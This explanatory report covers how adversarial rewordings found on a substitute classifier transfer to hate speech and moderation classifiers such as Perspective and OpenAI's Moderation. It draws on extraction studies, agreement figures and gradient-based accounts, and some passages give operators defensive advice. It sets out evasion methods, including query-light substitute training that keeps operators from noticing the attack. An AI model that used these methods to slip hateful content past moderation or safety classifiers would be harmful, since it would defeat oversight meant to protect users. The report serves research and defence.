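# Transferability of adversarial examples between hate speech classifiers

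## What does it mean for an attack on a hate speech classifier to transfer?

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is hateful. Social media platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and companies that build language models run them on training data and the models' output. Anyone who wants to keep a hateful post online therefore has a reason to reword it until the classifier no longer flags it. The attack transfers if the same rewording also gets the post past a second classifier that the attacker didn't use to find the rewording.

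Definitions of hate speech differ somewhat between classifiers. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on text written by language models. It adopted the United Nations' definition, which covers any communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity.

### Scores, labels and thresholds

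Most classifiers compute a number, usually between 0 and 1, before they assign a label. The best-known is Perspective API, a free Google service. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists a main score for "toxicity" (roughly, rudeness that drives people out of a discussion) and further scores for categories such as identity attacks, threats and insults. The sample comment in Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API* gets a toxicity score of 0.9. Such a score is usually read as the share of people who would perceive the comment as toxic, not as a measure of how vicious it is. In a GitHub discussion about Detoxify, an open-source classifier with similar scores, 0.8 is taken to mean that about eight people in ten would perceive the comment as toxic.

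Whoever runs the classifier then picks a decision threshold, the score above which a text counts as hateful. With s(x) for the score of a text x and τ for the threshold, the label is

f(x) = 1 (hateful) if s(x) > τ, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The reply in the Detoxify discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point and adds that the right value depends on which mistakes the user can tolerate. The classifier can pass a hateful text or flag a harmless one, and an attacker can aim for either. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, calls these false negative and false positive attacks, respectively. When people ask whether an attack on a hate speech classifier transfers, they are asking about evasion, which is a false negative attack.

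The opposite error, flagging harmless text, still matters to an operator choosing a threshold, and it happens even without an attacker. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless texts written by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. Among the texts that human annotators judged not hateful, 53% of GPT-4's contained profanity, against 17% of GPT-3.5's. Lowering τ to catch more reworded hate would flag still more harmless texts. A success rate that combines both errors is of little use for judging evasion.

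Perspective API appears in much of the research on this subject, but it will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun a transfer experiment that had Perspective as its target.

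### Altered words instead of altered pixels

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used it for images altered so slightly that a viewer hardly notices, but which a neural network gets wrong after recognising the originals. Such changes are easy to make because an image is a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can change every one of them by a tiny amount.

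Changes to text can't be made arbitrarily small, as changes to an image can, and a reader can see every one of them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) names two difficulties with language: text is discrete, and the altered version has to respect the meaning of the original. Shen and colleagues write their definition in the image notation, as an original plus a perturbation smaller than some limit ε, but in their experiments they track the share of words changed and how far the meaning has drifted. One widely used word-replacement method, run against Perspective, changed about 12% of the words, which is enough for a reader to notice.

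For text, an adversarial example therefore has to be defined by a reader's judgement, as a text altered so that a classifier changes its answer but a human reader would not.

Goodfellow, who helped write the 2013 paper, notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example. He prefers a broader one that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Readers of a transfer study need to check which definition it uses, since a percentage of all attempts can differ greatly from a percentage of the successful ones.

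Researchers sort the alterations into three levels. Take the invented and harmless sentence "All Plovians are dull" as a stand-in for a hateful one.

- A character-level alteration misspells a word or swaps in a similar-looking letter, as in "All Plovians are dulll".
- A word-level alteration replaces a word with a near-synonym: "All Plovians are tedious".
- A sentence-level alteration paraphrases the whole text, for instance as "I have yet to meet an interesting Plovian".

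### Transfer in notation

A transfer involves two classifiers. The target model, f_t, is the one whose errors the attacker or researcher cares about. The substitute model, f_s, which many papers call a surrogate, is the one the attacker uses to prepare the altered texts. It may be a downloaded model or one the attacker trained to imitate the target. Let h be the judgement of human readers, x the original text and x' the altered one.

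Before the alteration, all three agree that the text is hateful:

h(x) = f_s(x) = f_t(x) = 1.

Such a text is eligible for the test. The attack has transferred if, afterwards,

f_s(x') = 0 and f_t(x') = 0, while h(x') = 1.

Each condition rules out a case that shouldn't count as transfer. If the target had already classified x as not hateful, the alteration didn't cause the mistake. If f_t(x') is still 1, the alteration fooled only the substitute. If readers no longer find x' hateful, both classifiers are correct to classify it as not hateful.

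Whether an attack transfers depends on the target's threshold as well as its model. Suppose both classifiers use τ = 0.7, and a text scores 0.93 on the substitute and 0.88 on the target. After the alteration, it scores 0.41 on the substitute and 0.64 on the target. Both labels flip, so the attack has transferred. If the target's score had dropped only to 0.74, the attack would have failed, even though the alteration lowered the score. The attack would also have failed with a target score of 0.64 if the target's operator had set the threshold at 0.6.

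A direct attack instead searches for the alteration by querying the target repeatedly. The word-replacement method that Shen and colleagues ran against Perspective needed an average of 329 queries per text. They point out that an attacker who works on a substitute interacts less with the platform and so runs into fewer rate limits and posting limits. The platform's operator therefore need not see the stream of near-identical submissions that might reveal a direct attack. Shen and colleagues tried both kinds of attack, and *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and Kolbe, September 2026) replicated the results for both. It also found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust than its predecessor.

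### How researchers found transfer and turned it into an attack

Evasion of text filters predates the deep learning research on it. NIST traces work on misleading the linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. But researchers first observed transfer between neural networks with images.

Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network can also fool others, though they had expected each network's weaknesses to be specific to its own training run. They trained six small classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each classifier, they altered images until it got all of them wrong, then tested those images on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. They also report that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples fooled a network trained on an entirely different set of digits.

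In those results, altered images carried over between two linear classifiers that differed in a single training setting 87.1% of the time in one direction and 11.7% in the other, though the set that carried over better was also more heavily altered. Some of the apparent transfer was ordinary classifier error. One classifier misclassified 22.7% of the images prepared on another, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the untouched images. This is the reason for restricting the test to texts that both models classify correctly beforehand.

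A few years later, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) turned this observation into a method. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, they attacked a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online service, without knowing its design or training data. They sent it inputs, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and altered images to fool the substitute. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

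In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did the same to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to each classifier to train a logistic regression substitute, then used the substitute to alter images. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the altered images wrong, and Google's got 88.94% wrong. Once trained, the substitute could produce any number of altered images without further queries. They also defined transferability formally, as the number of inputs on which one model changes its answer after an alteration computed for another. Researchers have since turned that count into a rate in several ways.

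The Amazon and Google figures, which people still cite as evidence that commercial systems are easy to attack, are weaker evidence than they sound. The researchers uploaded the MNIST digits and had each service train a model on them, so they did not attack a product that the public was using. The models were only about 92% accurate before the attack, and the researchers counted errors over all 10,000 altered test images, including those the models would have got wrong anyway. The alteration could shift each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change. According to its documentation, Amazon's service also used logistic regression, the same technique as the most successful substitute trained with few queries. These results don't automatically carry over to classifiers that handle language. The experiments did establish that an attacker can exploit transfer using only the target's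 labels.

Transfer was never uniformly high, even for images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their account of a contest organised by Google Brain, that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

### What the attacker can observe

How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the target. Kurakin and colleagues, NIST and Goodfellow all describe levels of attacker knowledge, though they divide and name them slightly differently.

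| Access to the target model | What the attacker can learn | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Parameters and gradients, hence which words weigh most in the score | White-box |
| Scores | A number for every text submitted | Black-box with probing; score-based |
| Labels only | "Hateful" or "not hateful" for every text submitted | Black-box with probing; decision-based |
| No contact | Nothing before the final text goes out | Black-box without probing |

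The gradient in the top row measures how a model's output would change if its input changed slightly. NIST uses the term gray-box for intermediate cases, where an attacker may, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to its training data.

An attacker loses a lot of information when the classifier returns only labels instead of scores. If the threshold is 0.7 and a rewording lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.75, an attacker who sees scores can tell that the rewording helped, but one who sees only labels gets "hateful" both times and learns almost nothing. Papernot and colleagues note of their MetaMind attack that real attackers more often have labels, which carry less information about the model. An attacker who can't query the target at all must prepare the text on other models and hope that the target shares their weaknesses.

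All of this describes the attacker's access to the target. A transfer attack also involves a substitute, which the attacker usually knows fully, having trained or downloaded it. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the substitute's gradients, which is a white-box attack, but needs only black-box access to the target. The same attack can therefore be called white-box or black-box, depending on which model is meant. A "white-box success rate" could be the share of texts that fooled the substitute, or the result of an attack on a target whose parameters were known.

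The term "black-box" is also unclear by itself. In *HateBench*, an attacker with black-box access to the target receives both labels and scores. In both Papernot papers, the attacker uses only labels. Amazon's service also offered confidence values, but the researchers deliberately ignored them. NIST's summary wrongly describes the Papernot substitute models as learning from score-based queries. In the strictest setting that Kurakin and colleagues describe, the attacker cannot query the target at all. Goodfellow asked in 2018 that every paper on black-box attacks state exactly what access the attacker has. For transfer, that statement has to cover both the source model and the target.

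## How is a substitute model built, and how well does it copy the target?

An attacker can obtain a substitute in two ways. The first is to train a classifier on public texts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, or to download one that somebody else trained this way. This doesn't involve the target, so its operator sees nothing. The second is to train the substitute on the target's own outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind's image classifier. Researchers call this second method model extraction or model stealing.

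### Public labels or the target's own answers

Plenty of public data is available for training a substitute. Shen and colleagues tested classifiers on ten labelled collections of human-written text, the largest of which holds more than 220,000 comments from Wikipedia. Detoxify's original model, which anyone can download, was trained on that collection. Such a substitute may share some training data with the target. Perspective does well on the same comments, and Shen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on some of them.

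Public labels follow the dataset creators' definition of hate speech, which may differ from the target's. One collection of tweets counts a text as hate speech if it targets, threatens or incites violence against people because of an identifying trait. Another also counts language meant to humiliate or insult. Even a substitute that learns the first collection's labels perfectly will miss some insults that a target trained on the second flags. Labels taken from the target's own outputs reflect both its definition and its mistakes.

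Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two things an attacker might want from a substitute. Accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly, with human labels as the standard. Fidelity, which the hate speech studies call agreement, takes the target as the standard:

agreement = (number of texts with f_s(x) = f_t(x)) / (number of texts tested).

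*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines an extraction attack as one in which the attacker must reach a chosen level of agreement with the target within a fixed number of queries. Agreement conflicts with accuracy whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats them.

Training a substitute on the target's answers instead of public labels helps more when the two differ more. Jagielski and colleagues measured the benefit for an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained substitutes of two sizes on 1.3 million public images, once with the public labels and once with the target's answers. The larger substitute agreed with the target 95.1% of the time when trained on the public labels and 96.2% when trained on the target's answers, by a lenient measure that considers the five most likely of 1,000 categories. The gain was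 small for more than a million queries. It is probably larger for hate speech, because definitions of hate speech vary more than definitions of dogs and cars.

A substitute that gave the same answer as the target on every possible input would be fooled by exactly the same alterations. Jagielski and colleagues call this a functionally equivalent copy and prove that, for some networks, the number of queries needed to get one grows exponentially with the network's width. In practice, they recovered networks almost exactly, but only when the networks had a single hidden layer and returned their raw outputs at high precision. Hate speech classifiers are much deeper, so the attacker has to use a substitute that learns from examples and copies the target imperfectly.

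### How *HateBench* copied three classifiers

Shen and colleagues copied Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, a downloadable classifier trained on 13 collections of tweets. They queried these with texts written by language models from their own collection, dropping some harmless ones to leave 3,641 hateful and 3,641 harmless texts. They trained the copies on a random 80% (about 5,800 texts) and kept the rest for testing.

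Write x_k for the k-th training text, y_k for the target's answer to it and g(x_k) for the substitute's score. Training adjusts the substitute's parameters to make the average squared error as small as possible:

L = (1/n) · Σ (g(x_k) − y_k)², summed over the n training texts.

If the target flags a text (y = 1) and the substitute gives it 0.9, that text adds 0.01 to the sum. If the substitute gives it 0.4, the text adds 0.36 and so has more influence on training. The formula contains no human labels, so if the target passes "All Plovians are dull", training moves the substitute towards passing it too, however a person would label the sentence.

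The paper describes y_k as the returned label, although its attacker also receives scores, and whether the attacker has scores affects transfer. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, an early study of extraction and transfer for text. They copied classifiers that sort reviews by sentiment, and news and blog posts by topic, then used the copies to craft altered texts by adding typos. The altered news texts fooled the target 47.5% of the time when the copy was trained with scores, and 33.0% when it was trained with labels only. The copy's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 90.0%, so labels were enough to learn the task, but they made the copy less useful for finding texts that fool the target.

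This defence is easy to adopt if the operator's users don't need the scores. He et al. also tried adding random noise to the scores. Enough noise brought the figure for news down to 20.0%, but it also cut the target's accuracy from 94.5% to 76.4%, which makes the defence impractical.

Shen and colleagues used BERT (109 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) as substitutes. Both are general language models, pretrained on large amounts of text, that can learn a specific task from only a few thousand examples. One of the targets, TweetHate, is also a RoBERTa model, according to the paper's list of classifiers. One of the six substitute-target pairs therefore has matching architectures, which matters when comparing results across pairs, although the paper describes its setting as one where the architectures differ.

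### Agreement and accuracy of the copies

Becker and colleagues repeated the extraction on the same collection. OpenAI had deprecated the older Moderation model by then, so they copied its successor. The Moderation rows below therefore compare copies of two different targets.

| Substitute | Target | Agreement, Shen and colleagues | Agreement, Becker and colleagues | Accuracy, Shen and colleagues | Accuracy, Becker and colleagues |
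|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Perspective | 95.5% | 94.6% | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa | Moderation | 93.6% | 92.2% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa | TweetHate | 95.5% | 94.3% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| BERT | Perspective | 95.0% | 95.1% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| BERT | Moderation | 93.3% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| BERT | TweetHate | 93.3% | 92.2% | 83.9% | 86.2% |

Good accuracy alone can't explain such high agreement. Two classifiers that are each right 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 74.5% of texts (0.85² + 0.15²). The copies must have learned many of the target's mistakes. Perspective was wrong on 17.9% of the full collection. If its error rate on the test texts was about the same, a copy that disagrees with it on 4.5% of them repeats at least about three quarters of its errors.

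Shen and colleagues conclude that the more powerful RoBERTa copies the target better than BERT does. Becker and colleagues could not confirm this on the original collection, where BERT agreed slightly more often with two of the three targets. With roughly 1,450 test texts, chance alone shifts each agreement figure by about one percentage point either way, so most of the differences between the two architectures mean little. Becker and colleagues attribute the slightly lower agreement in their own runs partly to unstable training. They also note that the original study had no separate validation set, so its training settings may have been tuned to its test texts.

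When Becker and colleagues trained substitutes on a newer and larger collection of generated texts, agreement again fell between 92.1% and 94.7%. The accuracy of both TweetHate copies dropped to 78.7%, yet they still agreed with TweetHate on about 93% of texts. (A language model had supplied most of the labels for that collection, so the accuracy figures contain some labelling error.)

All of these figures come from texts much like those the substitutes were trained on, and half the texts in the original collection were hateful. Agreement on real posts could be quite different. If 1% of a platform's posts were hateful, a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect classifier on 99% of posts but disagree on every hateful one. An operator who wants to know how well someone could copy a classifier for evasion should therefore measure agreement on hateful texts separately.

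### How many answers the attacker needs

Shen and colleagues also trained RoBERTa copies on smaller samples and measured the target success rate, the share of attacked texts that got past the target once altered. Against TweetHate, the rate was 23.3% with 100 training texts and 49.6% with the full training set, which was about 58 times as large. With 4,000 texts, the rate against one of the targets had already reached about 47%. Using the full set instead of 100 texts also kept the altered texts closer in meaning to the originals, raising similarity from 0.838 to 0.873 on a scale where 1 means identical.

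An operator would have trouble spotting a hundred queries among ordinary traffic. Becker and colleagues found broadly the same trend, but the rate against TweetHate dropped more sharply with a small training set when they used a fresh sample of attacked texts. Small copies of the newer Moderation model did much worse than small copies of the other two targets. The 23.3% is therefore weak evidence for what a hundred queries would achieve elsewhere.

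More queries don't always help, either. He and colleagues queried the target with as many texts as it had been trained on, then with five times as many. The share of altered texts that fooled the target rose from 47.5% to 53.6% for news, from 35.5% to 43.3% for Yelp reviews and from 64.9% to 76.5% for blog posts, but fell from 48.6% to 47.3% for Trustpilot reviews.

The copy's accuracy also depends on which texts the attacker sends. He et al. copied the blog classifier, which was 97.1% accurate, using product reviews or news articles instead of blog posts. With about 700 queries, the copy trained on reviews reached only 36.8% accuracy, and the one trained on news reached 18.0%. With about 7,100 queries, which cost about seven dollars at Google's prices at the time, the copies reached 88.2% and 83.1%.

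Unlabelled data can replace some of the target's answers when training a substitute. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs using its answers to 250 queries and a large set of photographs that they never submitted to it. The copy agreed with the target on 96.4% of test images, compared with 94.7% for a copy trained in the ordinary way on 4,000 answers. At least for images, a limit on queries therefore protects a classifier less than one would expect from the limit alone.

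Extracting a substitute requires many queries to the target, which its operator may be able to detect. Shen and colleagues count one query to the target for each text attacked through a substitute, excluding the queries used to train it. Labeling the roughly 5,800 training texts takes as many queries as their word-replacement attack would need for about 18 texts if it queried Perspective directly. Shen and colleagues advise operators to look for extraction while the attacker is sending these training queries in bulk.

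### Does a faithful copy make an attack transfer?

Shen and colleagues write that the similarity between substitute and target directly determines whether the attack succeeds, and Jagielski and colleagues expect more adversarial examples to transfer when the substitute has higher fidelity. If two classifiers agree on 95% of texts, one might expect about 95% of the alterations that fool one to fool the other.

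In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the RoBERTa substitute agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of unaltered texts. After word replacement, 99.2% of the attacked texts got past the substitute, but only 47.1% got past Perspective. Because nearly all the altered texts got past the substitute, the rate at which the two models agreed on them was also close to 47.1%. Agreement fell by about half even though the attacked texts came from the same collection as the training texts.

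Agreement between the substitute and the target is measured on ordinary texts, most of which are easy to classify. Suppose the models give the same answer on 900 clear-cut texts out of 1,000 and agree on half of the other 100, which are borderline. Overall agreement is then 95%. An attacker, however, takes clearly hateful texts and replaces words until the substitute's answer flips. The search stops there, so each text ends up just past the substitute's decision threshold, where the two models agree half the time. The 95% figure therefore overstates how well the substitute matches the target on the attacker's texts.

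Jagielski and colleagues observed a drop of this kind with small pictures of clothing. They trained several copies on the same data, varying only the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters. The copies agreed with each other on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 67.1% of adversarial ones. Even with the same starting parameters and the same order of training data, the figures were 93.7% and 73.6%. They prepared the adversarial images on the original model rather than on a copy, so 67.1% is not a transfer rate, but it does show that copies can agree on most ordinary images and still disagree on many adversarial ones.

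An operator might still be able to use agreement to judge which copies are more dangerous, even if it overstates the danger. In the results of Shen and colleagues, ranking the six pairs by agreement gives almost the same order as ranking them by target success rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The correlation is weaker in the reproduction, at about 0.7, and on the newer collection, at about 0.4. Six pairs are too few to put much weight on any of these numbers.

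The size of the target success rate is even harder to predict. BERT's copy of TweetHate and RoBERTa's copy of Moderation had nearly equal agreement, 93.3% and 93.6%, but their target success rates were 20.8% and 32.7%. Shen and colleagues attacked only about 120 texts per pair, so that gap is barely larger than chance would produce. The difference is clearer in Becker and colleagues' results. Their RoBERTa copies of TweetHate and Perspective agreed with their targets on 94.3% and 94.6% of texts, and the attack changed about 18% of the words in both cases, but 59.7% of the altered texts got past TweetHate and 40.3% got past Perspective.

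The matching architecture may explain part of this, since TweetHate is a RoBERTa model. In the original experiment, a RoBERTa copy trained on 100 texts did about as well against TweetHate (23.3%) as a BERT copy trained on the full set (20.8%). Knowing the target's architecture can also raise agreement between the copy and the target, according to earlier work summarised in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), so the two effects are hard to separate.

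He and colleagues varied the architectures of the target and the copy, using their news classifier. Across eight pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 89.3% to 91.0%, but the share of altered texts that fooled the target ranged from 27.7% to 59.3%. They reported the copies' accuracy, not how often the copies agreed with their targets, and some targets may be more robust to typos than others. One comparison avoids the second problem because both copies were tested against the same target, built on the smaller version of BERT. A copy of the same size fooled it with 47.5% of the altered texts. A copy built on the larger version fooled it with only 37.2%, although it was slightly more accurate (90.7% against 90.5%).

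## Why does a text altered to fool one classifier sometimes fool another?

An attacker who works on a substitute classifier finds changes to a text that lower the substitute's hate speech score. The same changes fool the target classifier if they also lower the target's score below its threshold. This depends on how similarly the two models respond to the changes and how far below the substitute's threshold the attacker pushes the score.

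### A small step on the substitute

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out the usual explanation for classifiers with two labels. They use a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a hateful text, their loss is the score with its sign reversed, so raising the loss lowers the score.

The gradient ∇L lists, for every feature of the input, how fast the loss rises when that feature increases. An attacker with white-box access to the substitute can compute its gradient, ∇L_s, and move the input a distance ε in that direction, which raises the substitute's loss as fast as possible. The change is

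δ = ε · ∇L_s / ‖∇L_s‖,

where ‖∇L_s‖ is the length of the gradient, pictured as an arrow. If the step is small, the target's loss changes almost as it would along a straight slope:

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ · ∇L_t.

Inserting δ gives the rise in the target's loss,

ΔL_t ≈ ε · (∇L_s · ∇L_t) / ‖∇L_s‖ = ε ‖∇L_t‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1. If they are at right angles it is 0, and if it is negative, the step makes the target more confident that the text is hateful.

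An attacker with white-box access to the target would step along ∇L_t instead and raise the loss by ε‖∇L_t‖. The transferred attack achieves a fraction cos θ of that increase. With ε = 0.5, ‖∇L_t‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.6, the target's score falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. This flips the label of a text that started 0.5 above the target's threshold, but not that of a text that started 0.8 above it.

### Alignment, sensitivity and complexity

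Demontis and colleagues tested this account on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, they trained each substitute on different examples from those used to train the target, and they never queried the target.

Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, did predict transfer. The better aligned the models were, the closer the damage from a transferred attack came to that from a white-box attack on the target. An operator with a plausible substitute model can compute the alignment quickly without simulating an attack, but the calculation requires the target's gradients, which an outside attacker doesn't have.

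The gradient length ‖∇L_t‖ measures the target's sensitivity and does not depend on the substitute. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, tends to shorten the gradients, and in these experiments it made models harder to fool. But gradient length is only a useful comparison between models of the same type. One of the logistic classifiers had the longest gradients of all the models tested on digits, but it wasn't the most vulnerable.

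The formula doesn't include the substitute's complexity and describes a single small step, whereas real attacks take many. A very flexible model can have a bumpy loss, so the attacker's search ends on a bump that may not exist even in the same kind of model trained on other examples. A strongly regularised model has a smoother loss, with slopes more likely to match the target's. For each of five learning algorithms, the simpler of two substitutes transferred better on average under the same limit on changes to the input. On the digits, simple substitutes did about as well with a fifth of the training data.

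He and colleagues' smaller BERT copy did better than their larger one, which fits this pattern, although the smaller copy was also the same size as the target.

### Similar boundaries, different gradients

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five large networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so cos θ was close to 0 and small steps should hardly transfer.

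They altered 100 photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, once very slightly and once much more strongly. Every altered photograph fooled the network it was designed to fool. The table shows how many also fooled another network, with random noise for comparison.

| Alteration | Typical change per pixel (scale 0 to 255) | Share that fooled another network |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, prepared on one network | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
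| Strong, prepared on one network | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| Random noise | about 24 | 14% to 33% |

The slight alterations behaved roughly as the formula predicts. The strong ones went beyond the range where a linear approximation is good, so the gradients at the starting point were no longer enough to predict the result. Some of their success came simply from the amount of change, as the results with noise show, but most of it did not.

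Liu and colleagues looked for the explanation in the decision boundaries, the places where a model's label changes. They altered one photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, one along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and one chosen at random, and mapped where each of five networks still recognised the fish. The five regions had much the same outline, and their edges were nearer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large enough change along that gradient therefore stops all five networks from recognising the fish, even if the direction that requires the smallest change differs between networks.

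VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the middle, where only that network misclassified the picture. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works can end up in such a hole and fool only VGG-16. This example uses one photograph and one pair of directions, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such holes are.

Two other results support the idea that transfer depends on similar boundaries. When Liu and colleagues altered photographs to fool four networks at once, at least 94% also fooled a fifth network, with smaller changes than in an attack on a single network. An alteration that works on four different networks is unlikely to depend on a flaw in just one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared versions of one image model saved from successive passes through its training data. Attacks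 made on the earlier versions kept more than 93% of their strength against the final one, a larger share than attacks made on models trained separately from a different random start.

Changing an input more doesn't always make it more likely to fool a second classifier. Liu and colleagues altered one photograph by increasing amounts along VGG-16's gradient and checked how another network classified it. The other network's answers went from right to wrong and back several times before they stayed wrong.

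### Words don't allow small steps

The first-order account relies on small changes to the input. A neural text classifier turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its gradient describes how the score would change if those numbers shifted slightly. But a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't match any actual word. The attacker has to choose a real word, whose embedding may be far from the original and in a different direction from the gradient. The new word can also change the meaning of the words around it.

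The angle θ between two models' gradients is undefined when those gradients refer to different features. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features the target uses, which is reasonable for images, where every model starts from pixels. Text classifiers first split the text into units (tokenisation), and they don't all do it the same way. For the misspelling "dulll", one model might use a single entry for unknown words, another several word fragments and a third five letters.

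The malware experiment is the closest Demontis and colleagues come to text. They represented each app as a list of 5,000 features, such as permissions, that were either present or absent, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them. Alignment still predicted transfer, and simpler substitutes still worked better, so the explanation can still hold when each change is all-or-nothing. Sentences are harder because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

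For text, a practical stand-in for the gradient is the drop in score when a word disappears:

importance of word w = s(x) − s(x without w).

An attacker who can change only one word will pick the word that is most important to the substitute. The target's score then falls by that word's importance to the target, which may be much smaller. The same applies to the malware attack, where the attacker can change only a limited number of features and picks those with the steepest slopes.

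### An example with three words

Suppose a text contains three words, A, B and C, that push the score towards "hateful". Each classifier calculates the score by adding the weights of the words present to a fixed number called the bias, here −2.0. It labels the text hateful if the score is above 0. Neutralising a word means replacing it with one that has weight 0.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Original score | After neutralising A | After neutralising A and B |
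|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Target | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Both classifiers give the original text the same score. An attacker working on the substitute first neutralises A, which has the largest weight there. This lowers the substitute's score by 2.0 and flips its label. The target's score drops by only 1.0, so it still flags the text and the attack does not transfer. If the attacker also neutralises B, both classifiers pass the text.

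The two models' weights are fairly similar, and the cosine of the angle between them is 4.0 / (2.29 × 2.06), or about 0.85. If the attacker could fade words out gradually, as one can darken a pixel, a step along the substitute's gradient would have to be only 31% longer to flip the target's label than to flip the substitute's. Because the attacker can only replace whole words, flipping the target's label takes two replacements instead of one.

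### Stopping at the first flip

The attacker in the example had no reason to change B, because the substitute no longer flagged the text. The word-replacement attacks that Shen and colleagues used also stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, so a target that gives slightly more weight to the unchanged words can still flag the text.

Demontis and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, from one that uses all the change allowed to make the model as wrong as possible. They used the second kind in their experiments because earlier research had found that it transfers better. The difference in transfer was large for the photographs that Liu and colleagues altered, even though both sets fooled the first network every time. A 100% success rate on the source model therefore does not show how much margin an attack has.

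Shen and colleagues didn't vary the stopping point, so we can't tell from their results how much stopping early lowers transfer between hate speech classifiers. Of their six pairs, the BERT copy of TweetHate needed the fewest word changes (12.2% of words) and had the lowest target success rate. But the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate needed only slightly more changes (14.3%) and had the highest target success rate, so margin can't be the whole explanation. If an attack that stops early has a low transfer rate, an operator can infer little about how well an attacker who keeps altering the text would do.

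An attacker who keeps changing words loses more of the text's original meaning. In the example, fooling the target requires changing two of the three words that made the text hateful, and the result may no longer be hateful. Even replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary can change the meaning. In the study described next, one news item fooled every model tested after "President Bush" was changed to "Chairman Bush".

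### A study of 63 text classifiers

The most systematic evidence on text comes from Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 models to sort news items by topic, and again to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The models differed in four respects:

- architecture: convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of neighbouring words; LSTMs, which process a text in order; and the BERT family, here BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT;
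- tokenisation: whole words, single characters, both together, or the word fragments that the BERT family uses;
- embeddings: word representations that start out random or come from one of several collections trained beforehand;
- capacity: the number of layers.

The researchers ran two word-replacement attacks on each model, both using synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. PWWS replaces the most influential words one by one, while a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines sets of replacements and keeps the most effective. For each model, they attacked 1,000 texts, picked 500 of the altered texts that had fooled it and gave them to the other models. The transfer rate is therefore conditional on a text having fooled the first model. They don't mention removing texts whose original versions the second model already misclassified, so ordinary mistakes may account for part of each rate.

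Some models are easier to fool than others whatever the source of the attack. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each target twice with identical settings but different random starting values, and measured transfer between the twins. Then they changed one factor at a time in the source model and recorded how far the transfer rate fell short of the twins' rate. The average shortfalls, in percentage points, were:

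| What differs between the models | News, PWWS | News, genetic algorithm | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

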